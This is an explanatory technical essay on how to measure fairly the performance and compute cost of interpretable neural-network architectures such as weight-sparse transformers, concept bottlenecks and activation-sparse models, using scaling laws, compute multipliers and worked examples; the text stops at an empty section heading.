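# How to Measure Fairly What an Interpretable Architecture Costs in Performance

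## What is being measured, and the background needed

An interpretable architecture is a neural network whose designers have restricted its structure so that people can follow how it computes its outputs. A network that has to keep most of its connections at zero, or pass its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, has fewer ways to fit its data than an ordinary network of the same size. It may therefore predict worse, or need more computing power to predict equally well. The interpretability tax is the capability lost to the restriction, or the extra resources needed to avoid losing it.

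Published estimates for language models vary widely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) estimate 8 to 14 times for their ParityTransformer. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that the design behind their model Steerling-8B has a small penalty that stays fixed with scale.

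These results measure different things. The figure of 100 to 1,000 covers both training and running a model, for small networks that complete Python code. The figure of 8 to 14 covers training alone, at a single model size, on web text. The Steerling result concerns whether the gap between an interpretable model and its ordinary counterpart widens as both get bigger. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a post by Steerling's developer, Guide Labs, uses the phrase "fixed tax", but in principle a model could show the same gap at every scale and still need eight times the compute.

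### Language models, loss and compute

The models are transformers or close variants. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 in the larger ParityTransformer). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other positions in the text into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, transforms each vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, and engineers call the running sum carried through the layers the residual stream. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

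The numbers in these matrices are the weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterward. The numbers the network computes from a particular piece of text are its activations, which change with every input.

Training tries to lower the loss, the average error of the predictions:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The larger ParityTransformer has a loss of about 2.81 nats per token on held-out text. Since e^2.81 is between 16 and 17, its uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among 16 or 17 equally likely tokens. If an interpretable model's loss is 0.1 nats higher than that of its dense baseline (the ordinary, unconstrained model it is compared with), the probability it gives the correct token is about 10 percent lower, taking the geometric mean.

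Losses in nats per token are hard to compare between papers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and caution that their fitted constants depend on that choice. The Python models of Gao and colleagues use a vocabulary of 2,048. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and its loss is an average over masked positions. A loss gap is therefore meaningful only between models that share a tokenizer, held-out text and the same kind of training objective. Loss also differs from ability on downstream tasks, the benchmarks that test what a model can do.

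The usual measure of training cost is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues add these up to 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The rule is accurate for ordinary transformers. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared it with a full operation count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. However, papers differ in what N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla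 Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann's group counted them.

Interpretable models often break the assumptions behind the rule. Some use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and others have zero weights that the hardware still multiplies. People who count compute differently can therefore get quite different values for the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the interpretable model needs to reach the dense baseline's loss.

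### The scaling law

Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss from its finite training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58 nats.

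Doubling both N and D takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.17, to 2.41. Doubling both again lowers it by only 0.14. A loss gap of a given size therefore corresponds to more and more compute as models improve, and an architecture's performance penalty can move in different directions depending on whether it is measured in nats or FLOPs.

The formula can also be used to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. A division is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. Hoffmann's group looked for this division with IsoFLOP sweeps: at each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of many sizes, giving smaller models more tokens to keep total compute the same, and found the size with the lowest loss. They concluded that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*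 (2025) derives from the formula that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly depends on compute when α and β are about equal. In practice that ratio is about 20. Hoffmann's group tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget because it was trained on four times the data. Comparing an interpretable model with a baseline whose budget was divided as badly as Gopher's would underestimate the performance lost to interpretability.

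These constants are good enough to illustrate the formula, but they predict losses poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the formula with these constants did not fit them. One reason is that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by around 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Another is that the original fitting program stopped too early. Their refit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and gives 2.53 nats instead of 2.58 for the example above. The 0.05 difference matters because Mack and colleagues treat an interpretable and a dense model as matched when their losses are within 1 percent, about 0.03 nats. Extrapolation adds more error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's forecasts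 get worse the further a large run lies beyond the small runs used for fitting.

### The constraints under study

In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are exactly zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes each neuron in such a model as connecting to a few dozen others, rather than the thousands typical of an ordinary network. To train these models, Gao and colleagues zero out all but the largest weights in each matrix after every update, and they tighten the limit as training goes on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. The resulting circuits are small enough to draw. For example, the circuit one model uses to close a Python string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening quote, another registers whether it was single or double, and an attention head copies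 that information to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can also be explained one at a time.

Activation sparsity limits how many internal units can be nonzero on a given token, without constraining the weights. The ParityTransformer applies it just before every MLP, in effect replacing the vector there with a short list of features, each with a strength, from a very large catalogue. Anything not on the list is lost to the MLP. Such a catalogue would normally be an enormous matrix that takes a lot of memory and is slow to load. Mack and colleagues instead compute each entry from its index with a few bit operations, chosen so that any two entries are nearly perpendicular.

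A concept bottleneck routes predictions through units tied to human-labelled concepts. In the original form, the network maps an input to concept scores and then maps those scores to an answer, so training needs concept labels as well as correct answers. No list of concepts covers everything in text, so Steerling-8B has about 33,000 labelled concepts and an unlabelled channel for the remainder. Its score for any candidate token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and the channel. For the next word of a contract, the score might combine contributions from a concept for legal language, a concept for money, and the unlabelled channel. The more a model relies on the unlabelled channel, the less the bottleneck constrains the model, and the smaller the measured loss in performance will be.

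Some designs keep different kinds of information in separate streams. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the Backpack language model as an example. Backpack stores several "sense vectors" for each word, which stay the same in every context. For "bank", one might stand for rivers and another for finance. Attention only sets how much weight each sense gets, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the sense vectors. An edit to a sense vector therefore carries over predictably to every sentence that uses that sense.

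Modular designs split the work among subnetworks. The best-known kind is the mixture-of-experts model (MoE), in which a router sends each token to a few of many "experts". If a model has 64 equal experts and uses two per token, its total parameter count includes all 64, while its active parameter count includes only those two. Both counts also include any parameters the experts share. The router's choices show which experts handled each token, but an expert's specialty may not mean anything to a person. An MoE is also not weight-sparse in the sense used here because, as Gao and colleagues note, nearly all its weights are nonzero. Engineers mostly build MoEs to save compute, so the "tax" for this family could well be negative.

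These categories overlap. For example, the ParityTransformer's search through the catalogue comes from MoE routing, and Gao and colleagues add mild activation sparsity to their weight-sparse models. In all these designs, the interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so changing them directly changes the output. Gao, Meng and colleagues call such methods intrinsic.

Post-hoc interpretability methods are applied to an ordinary model after training. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate the first one's activations using a short list of features. The list resembles the one inside a ParityTransformer, but the original model never uses it. Post-hoc methods take extra compute, and their explanations may miss what the model is doing, but they leave its capability unchanged. This makes them the main alternative to an interpretable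 architecture. A developer who doesn't want to give up performance can train a dense model and study it afterwards, so a fair evaluation of an interpretable architecture should cover what it offers beyond that.

Two older techniques, pruning and quantization, raise the same problems of measurement. Pruning removes weights from a network, typically after training, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. The aim in both cases is usually a smaller or faster model, and nobody need understand the result. But the experiment has the same form as a test of the interpretability tax. A researcher imposes a constraint, compares the constrained model with an unconstrained one, and reports how little was lost. The answer depends on how well the researcher trained the unconstrained model, on which tasks were in the test, and on whether the two sides had equal budgets, so arguments over those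 choices carry over almost unchanged. (Pruning also turns up as a tool for measuring interpretability. The 12-node quotation-mark circuit is what remained after pruning away everything the task did not need.)

### Whether there has to be a tax

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against assuming that interpretability lowers performance. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her evidence is mostly from structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did equally well. In a 2018 credit-scoring challenge, the organizers told entrants to build a black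 box and then explain it, but an interpretable model performed no worse. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from being able to read the results and repair the data.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason for expecting this. The Rashomon set, as Rudin calls it, contains all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is within some small distance of the best. Many quite different models often fit finite data about equally well, so the set may be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a suspicion about what happens in practice, and concedes that the simple model may be hard to find. The training objective behind the three-rule list explicitly trades accuracy for simplicity by adding a penalty λ for each rule.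 A λ of 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one rule shorter.

This probably doesn't extend very far into language modelling. On the Broward County data, three rules already do as well as anything else tried, so extra capacity doesn't help. In the Chinchilla formula, the term A/N^α never reaches zero, so a bigger model always predicts slightly better, and a constraint that uses up capacity should raise the loss. Rudin does mention an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes and is about as accurate as the black boxes it was derived from. That is some evidence beyond tabular data, but an image classifier is still very different from a general-purpose language model.

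Gao and colleagues argue that hardware makes unstructured weight-sparse networks, in which the nonzero weights can fall anywhere, unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. A modern GPU does most of its arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against roughly 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. Scattered nonzero weights cannot fill these blocks. A chip designed for sparse networks would only partly help, because it would need extra area for the wiring that carries each weight individually to where it is used.

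This argument is strong but narrow. Part of the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from problems the paper describes as fixable, such as neurons that go dead during training and the lack of suitable software. A sparse network may still be able to reach a given loss, but it will take more machine time. The hardware limit applies to scattered weights. A bottleneck or a router that keeps its arithmetic in dense blocks avoids it, which is why Mack and colleagues scored their candidate features with ordinary matrix multiplication.

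So the two positions barely conflict. Rudin claims that an accurate and interpretable model exists for many datasets, while Gao's group is describing the machine time needed to train and run one particular kind of interpretable model. Both can be right, but neither establishes how much performance a concept bottleneck or a ParityTransformer has to lose. That has to be measured, and Rudin's criticism of a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows how the comparison can go wrong. The chart shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. Rudin asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame the difference on interpretability. Comparing a 2026 interpretable model with a dense model trained using an older recipe would be the same mistake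 in reverse, and the performance loss may then seem to vanish.

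## Choosing the unit of cost: loss gap, benchmark gap or extra compute

Researchers state the interpretability tax as a loss gap, a benchmark gap (the difference in scores on downstream tasks) or a compute multiplier. The same experiment can show no tax in one unit and a large tax in another. Mack and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens, then trained a dense model of the same configuration to about the same loss, 2.83 nats against 2.81. The ParityTransformer showed no tax on two benchmarks. It scored 38.5 percent against the dense model's 37.0 on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a passage, and 31.1 against 29.3 on LAMBADA, which asks for a passage's last word. But the dense model needed only 3 billion tokens to reach that loss, 6.7 times fewer, and the ParityTransformer also took 1.22 times as long per token. Multiplying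 the two gives a compute multiplier of about 8, the bottom of the published range of 8 to 14.

These results don't conflict. Mack's group held loss fixed and let compute vary, so the benchmark gap was likely to be near zero. An experimenter can fix compute and measure the shortfall in performance, or fix performance and measure the extra compute, and a reported gap of zero means little until the reader knows which one was fixed.

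### What the two gaps are good for

The loss gap is the easiest to measure, because every training run produces a loss, and that loss is meaningful even for small models that do no better than chance on a benchmark. But it is hard to tell how much a given gap matters, and turning it into a percentage makes this harder. Part of any loss is irreducible, so a percentage of the total understates the change in the part that a better model could remove. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term reducible loss for what remains after subtracting the irreducible loss E. If a dense model has a loss of 2.42 and E is 1.69, a gap of 0.06 nats is 2.5 percent of the loss but 8 percent of the reducible loss.

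The same gap in nats can also mean a different amount of lost compute for different models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the loss added to nine language models when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces some of their activations. The increase was 0.081 nats for GPT-2 and 0.089 for Llama-3.1-8B, but GPT-2 started from a loss of 3.96 and Llama from 2.73, where each further hundredth of a nat takes more compute to gain. These two models also use different tokenizers, so the Pythia models, which share a tokenizer and training data, make a cleaner comparison. With the autoencoder in place, the loss of Pythia-6.9B rises by 0.238 to 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. Comparing it with a model a fifth of its size is more informative than giving the rise in nats alone.

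The benchmark gap is closer to what users care about. It also works across tokenizers and training objectives, so it suits a diffusion model like Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times more training compute.

That comparison is useful to someone choosing among existing models, but it is hard to tell from it how much the concept bottleneck lowers performance, because the other models also differ from Steerling in data and training recipe. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from Steerling's smaller compute budget, so the bottleneck itself may lower scores by less than 10 percent. If Steerling's training data was better than its competitors', the bottleneck may lower scores by more. The 10 percent also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount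 of compute, since scores on some benchmarks rise quickly with compute and scores on others hardly move. The result therefore depends on which benchmarks the developer picks.

### Converting a loss gap into extra compute

With a scaling law for the dense baseline, a loss gap converts into a compute multiplier. Suppose the baseline's loss depends on its compute budget C as

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

This follows from the Chinchilla formula if every budget is divided optimally between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues show that the best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). With these values for N and D, A/N^α and B/D^β both shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). So b = αβ/(α+β), which is about 0.154 for the published α of 0.34 and β of 0.28.

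Now spend the same budget C on both models. The dense one reaches a loss of L₀ and the interpretable one does worse, at L₀ + Δ. Let C′ be the smaller budget on which a dense model would have done equally badly. Then

aC^(−b) = L₀ − E

aC′^(−b) = L₀ − E + Δ

Dividing the second line by the first removes a, and taking the 1/b power gives

compute multiplier = C/C′ = ((L₀ − E + Δ)/(L₀ − E))^(1/b)

The fraction in brackets is the interpretable model's reducible loss (its loss above E) divided by the baseline's. With b at 0.154, the exponent 1/b is about 6.5, so a small change in the fraction produces a large change in equivalent compute. Raising the reducible loss by 10 percent is equivalent to losing almost half the compute, and doubling it is equivalent to keeping only about 1/90.

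### A worked example: the Dual-Stream Transformer

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to a "token stream", which starts as the word vectors, and the MLPs write only to a "context stream", which starts at zero. The MLPs read the sum of both streams, as do the queries and keys that set the attention weights.

They also restrict how attention heads exchange information. Heads are units that work in parallel within an attention step, each on its own slice of the vector. In an ordinary transformer, any number in one slice can influence any number in another. In Kerce and Fox's recommended "Kronecker" design, a single weight for each pair of heads sets how much of one head's content passes to the other. With six heads, these weights form a 6 × 6 table that a researcher can read. In the strictest design, the restricted steps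 pass nothing between heads.

Kerce and Fox trained six-layer models on school texts in mathematics, science and reading, with a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens. The paper gives the model size as both 29 million and about 23 million parameters. The dense baseline reached a loss of 2.42. Kronecker mixing in the attention steps gave 2.48, independent heads gave 2.50, and independent mixing throughout, including the MLPs, gave 2.62. Kerce and Fox report these as increases of 2.5, 3.3 and 7.9 percent, and call the performance penalty "bounded and predictable".

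Converting the losses to extra compute requires values for E and b, but Kerce and Fox did not fit a scaling law. Using E = 1.69 and b = 0.154 from Hoffmann's group gives a compute multiplier of 1.7 for the Kronecker design and 4.8 for the fully independent one, although that group's models were mostly far larger and learned from different text. A reader who considers an 8 percent gap minor might still object to using nearly five times the compute.

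The multiplier also depends heavily on how good the baseline is. The table below applies gaps of 2.5 and 8 percent to hypothetical baselines with losses of 3.0 and 2.0. One column uses Hoffmann's constants, and the other uses those from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, in which E is 1.82 and b works out to 0.178.

| Baseline loss | Loss gap | Multiplier, Hoffmann constants | Multiplier, Besiroglu refit |
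|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5% (0.075 nats) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.0 | 8% (0.24 nats) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 2.5% (0.05 nats) | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 | 8% (0.16 nats) | 15 | 34 |

A constant percentage gap in loss corresponds to more and more extra compute as models improve. Between the two baselines, the reducible loss on Hoffmann's constants falls from 1.31 to 0.31 nats, a factor of more than four. The 8 percent gap falls only from 0.24 to 0.16 nats, because it is a percentage of the total loss, most of which is irreducible.

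The percentage gap may not stay constant. Kerce and Fox tested only one scale, whereas moving a dense model from a loss of 3.0 to 2.0 takes over ten thousand times more compute under the borrowed scaling law. They warn that the gap may widen for bigger models on more varied text. But it could also shrink, with the compute multiplier staying constant, if the interpretable model's reducible loss were always the same multiple of the baseline's.

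### How far to trust borrowed constants

At a baseline loss of 3.0, switching from one set of constants to the other barely changes the multiplier. At 2.0 it more than doubles the larger multiplier, from 15 to 34. The increase comes from the refit's higher E, which would raise the multiplier to about 59 if b stayed at 0.154. The refit's higher b then lowers it to 34. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds an exponent of about 0.1 on its own data. Combined with an E of 1.69, that would raise the multiplier of 3.0 in the table to 5.4. (This example only shows the sensitivity. Mixing constants from separate fits is bad practice, since each fit estimates E and b together.) Even fitting the law to one's own runs leaves a wide range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that equally good fits to the same runs could give estimates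 of the compute needed for a target loss that differ 14-fold to 146-fold.

Kerce and Fox's results show that the borrowed constants don't suit their data. In another set of runs, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and a token stream that keeps the original word vectors unchanged through every layer, the dense model had a loss of 1.80 and the Kronecker model 1.84. With E at 1.69, the formula gives a multiplier of 7.5 for these runs, against 1.7 before, although the gap in nats is smaller. With the refitted E of 1.82, the formula has no solution, because the dense model, though tiny, already has a loss below the level that is supposed to be irreducible. School texts are evidently more predictable than the text behind the Chinchilla fits. If their true E were 1.0, for example, the multipliers for the original runs would be about 1.3 and 2.4 instead of 1.7 and 4.8.

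The loss gap is also measured from a "dense baseline" that already has two streams. In separate one-epoch runs with Kronecker mixing, merging the streams lowered the loss from 2.67 to 2.58, so the split raises the loss by about 3.5 percent, which the headline figures leave out. If the same percentage applied to the main runs, an ordinary transformer would have reached about 2.34, and the multipliers calculated with Hoffmann's constants would be 3.6 and 10. However, the formula holds only at equal compute, and Kerce and Fox equalized training samples instead. Kronecker mixing replaces a matrix of about 266,000 weights with one of 36, so the constrained models are smaller and used less compute than the formula requires. Correcting for that would lower the multipliers. The paper has no downstream tasks, so the benchmark gap is unknown.

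A figure like 1.7 is therefore a rough conversion between units, not a measurement. The direct method is to train several dense models on smaller budgets and find the budget at which one would match the interpretable model's loss. This needs no estimate of E as long as that budget falls between ones that have actually been run. Mack's group matched losses this way at 1.3 billion parameters. It would take little compute for models that fit on a single desktop graphics card, as Kerce and Fox's did.

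### The GPT-4 autoencoder and "loss recovered"

Interpretability researchers used the compute unit before any of these architectures appeared. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. To measure how much the features missed, they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. The resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes as "roughly 10x less compute".

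On the metric that researchers normally used, the same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent. The metric is called loss recovered, and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for autoencoders, defines it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the intact model's loss, H* is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and one no better than zeros scores 0. A score of 98.2 percent means the autoencoder increased the loss by 1.8 percent as much as zeroing did.

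But zeroing wipes out everything the network has computed up to that layer, which does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score. GPT-4's actual losses are secret, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 10. A score of 98.2 percent then corresponds to a loss of 2.144, a gap of 0.144 nats. On Hoffmann's constants, that gap is equivalent to losing all but a twelfth of the training compute, even though the score sounds nearly perfect.

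A less damaging reference point helps somewhat. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activations with their average over a batch, on the grounds that zeros push a network into states it does not normally enter and inflate the apparent damage. If averaging raised the loss to 6 in the invented example, the score would drop to 96.4 percent with no change in the autoencoder. The score still depends on how much an arbitrary intervention hurts the model. Comparing against dense models of known compute avoids this problem but requires having such models. OpenAI had a series of them built like GPT-4.

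The tenfold figure for GPT-4 and the ParityTransformer's 8 to 14 measure different things, though they are similar in size. Nobody has to use the damaged GPT-4, so the tenfold loss describes only what the explanation leaves out, whereas the ParityTransformer's figure describes a loss in the model itself. The autoencoder also sits at a single layer, while the ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before every MLP. Reconstructing all of GPT-4's layers at once would presumably do more damage.

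### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, apply the same idea to changes that improve models. They use a unit called the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques such as giving a model a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step, which researchers had tested on different benchmarks with different scales. They measure the performance of a model trained on compute C, divided optimally, with and without the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the compute that a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. The gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20.

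An interpretability constraint works like an enhancement with a gain below 1, and the compute multiplier is the reciprocal of that gain. Davidson's group cite earlier work by Hilton and colleagues on a similar unit, "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute that would match a given model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "effective training compute" to combine bigger training runs with better algorithms, and estimates that it grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining. At that pace, a compute multiplier of 10 would set a developer back by a bit less than a year. This delay is perhaps the most intuitive measure of the constraint's effect.

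Davidson and colleagues are frank about where the unit breaks down, and most of their warnings carry over.

One problem is that the multiplier can be defined in two ways. The formula above measures how little compute a dense model would need to match the interpretable one. An equally legitimate definition measures how much compute the interpretable model would need to match the dense one. The two answers differ if the compute gap changes with scale. For example, suppose the dense baseline has a loss of 2.0 and the interpretable model is 0.16 nats worse at every budget. With Hoffmann's constants, the first definition gives a multiplier of 15 and the second gives about 110, because the interpretable model has to make up the 0.16 nats on a flatter part of its loss curve. Once the dense model is within 0.16 nats of the irreducible loss E, the interpretable model can never match it.

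That last case is plausible because different kinds of model can have different irreducible losses. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models than for ordinary language models. The first definition is safer to calculate because it needs only the baseline's curve. The second is closer to what a developer with a capability target wants to know, but it also requires scaling runs for the interpretable model.

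The multiplier also becomes very large wherever extra compute barely helps the baseline. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, Davidson's group calculated a gain of 1,200,000. They distrust the straight-line fit used to calculate such numbers, and add that a high gain may only mean that scaling does little for that benchmark. The same doubts apply to a multiplier for an interpretable model near the irreducible loss.

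Gains also vary by task. Toolformer, a model that can call a calculator and a search engine, gained a factor of more than 20 on factual knowledge and almost nothing on translation. The effect of a constraint could be just as uneven, with a modest multiplier on average loss and a very large one on a particular skill.

The first step requires a plain model whose compute budget is divided well between parameters and training tokens. The dense model in the ParityTransformer comparison had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens, or 2.3 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would be normal. A smaller dense model trained on more tokens would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the true multiplier is probably higher than 8.

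### Which unit suits which decision

A developer deciding whether to train an interpretable model needs to know the compute multiplier at a loss close to their target. A multiplier measured on a small model with a loss of 3.0 is a poor guide to a large model with a loss of 2.0, as the table shows. If the budget is fixed, the developer needs the loss or benchmark gap at that budget instead, because they will have to accept the weaker model. Publishing both models' raw losses along with any percentage takes little effort and lets others redo the conversion when better constants are available.

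Serving a model brings in a separate multiplier, for the compute per token once training is over. Davidson and colleagues note that one-time costs matter most for demonstrating a capability and running costs matter most for large-scale deployment. Let r be the compute a dense model would use over its service life, divided by its training compute. The interpretable model's total cost relative to the dense one is then

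(training multiplier + r × serving multiplier)/(1 + r)

Suppose an interpretable model takes 8 times as much compute to train as a dense model and 1.2 times as much per token to serve. (Mack's group measured a training slowdown of about eightfold but did not report a figure for serving.) If r, the ratio of the dense model's serving compute to its training compute, is 10, the interpretable model uses 1.8 times as much compute in total. Serving does not lower the multiplier in this way for the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, because their factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to inference as well as training. Whoever serves the model should report both the compute needed to serve it and the benchmark gap on tasks like those its users bring, because users never see the loss.

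In research, even a huge multiplier can be acceptable if there is enough compute to train a model that shows the behaviour being studied. A small model is enough to study how a network closes a quotation mark, and training one takes little compute even after a thousandfold increase. But Gao's group would like to build a series of weight-sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, so at the current multiplier a weight-sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Matching GPT-3 would therefore take roughly 1.5 to 15 times the training compute of GPT-4, unless the fixable inefficiencies turn out to account for much of the multiplier.

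## Deciding which resources to hold equal

The rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token often doesn't hold for interpretable models, so a researcher comparing one with a dense baseline must decide which resources to count and which to hold equal. The candidates include total parameters, nonzero parameters, training FLOPs, training tokens, wall-clock time, memory and the compute needed to run the finished model.

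*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that parameter counts, FLOPs and speed can rank the same models in opposite orders. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of weights at every layer, so it has few parameters for its quality but does as much arithmetic as a model with separate weights for each layer. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, has a huge number of parameters but does little arithmetic for its size. The Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, is a more extreme example. The base model has 86.5 million parameters with patches 8 pixels wide and 95.3 million with patches 64 pixels wide, but the 8-pixel version does 84 times as many FLOPs and takes 65 times as long per image.

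Matching compute can also make a comparison unfair. Dehghani and colleagues criticize one comparison in which the new model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. To match its compute, its developers shrank the baseline, BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, which left it too small to compete. When no single comparison is fair, Dehghani and colleagues recommend showing several.

### One sparse model under several budgets

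A small activation-sparse model shows how much the choice matters. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer transformers on the same 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. In the model they studied more closely, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most strongly activated can contribute on any token. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per MLP reached the same loss. The counts below are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude the embedding weights.

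| Resource | Sparse model | Dense model with the same loss | Sparse ÷ dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 4.9 billion | 4.9 billion | 1 |
| Stored weights | 22.3 million | 3.9 million | 5.7 |
| Weights needed for one token | 11.8 million | 3.9 million | 3.0 |
| Active neurons per MLP | 8 | up to 1,024 | 1/128 |

Counting tokens would show no interpretability tax here, and counting active neurons would show that the sparse model uses far fewer. But the sparse model needs 5.7 times the memory for its weights. It also needs about 5.7 times the FLOPs with ordinary dense code, which multiplies everything. Code that skipped the inactive neurons in the forward pass would lower the FLOP ratio to 3 but no further, because the model has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the top eight.

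Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense model with the full 8,192 neurons per MLP, using the same number of weights and training tokens as the sparse one. The formula they fitted to their runs predicts a loss of about 1.30 for this dense model if every neuron counts as active, whereas the sparse model's measured loss is 1.47. The sparse model's loss is therefore roughly 0.15 nats higher than this baseline's, although it matches the other baseline's.

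This matters for the paper's optimistic suggestion that very sparse transformers may not have to give up performance. The formula implies that widening the MLPs 2.3 times makes up for cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8, and the paper points out that mixture-of-experts models gain width without a proportional rise in compute. But those models can do this because choosing which units to run takes them little compute. The paper's sparse transformer has no such method, so the compute its MLPs use rises in proportion to their width.

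### Weight-sparse transformers: what the zeros cost

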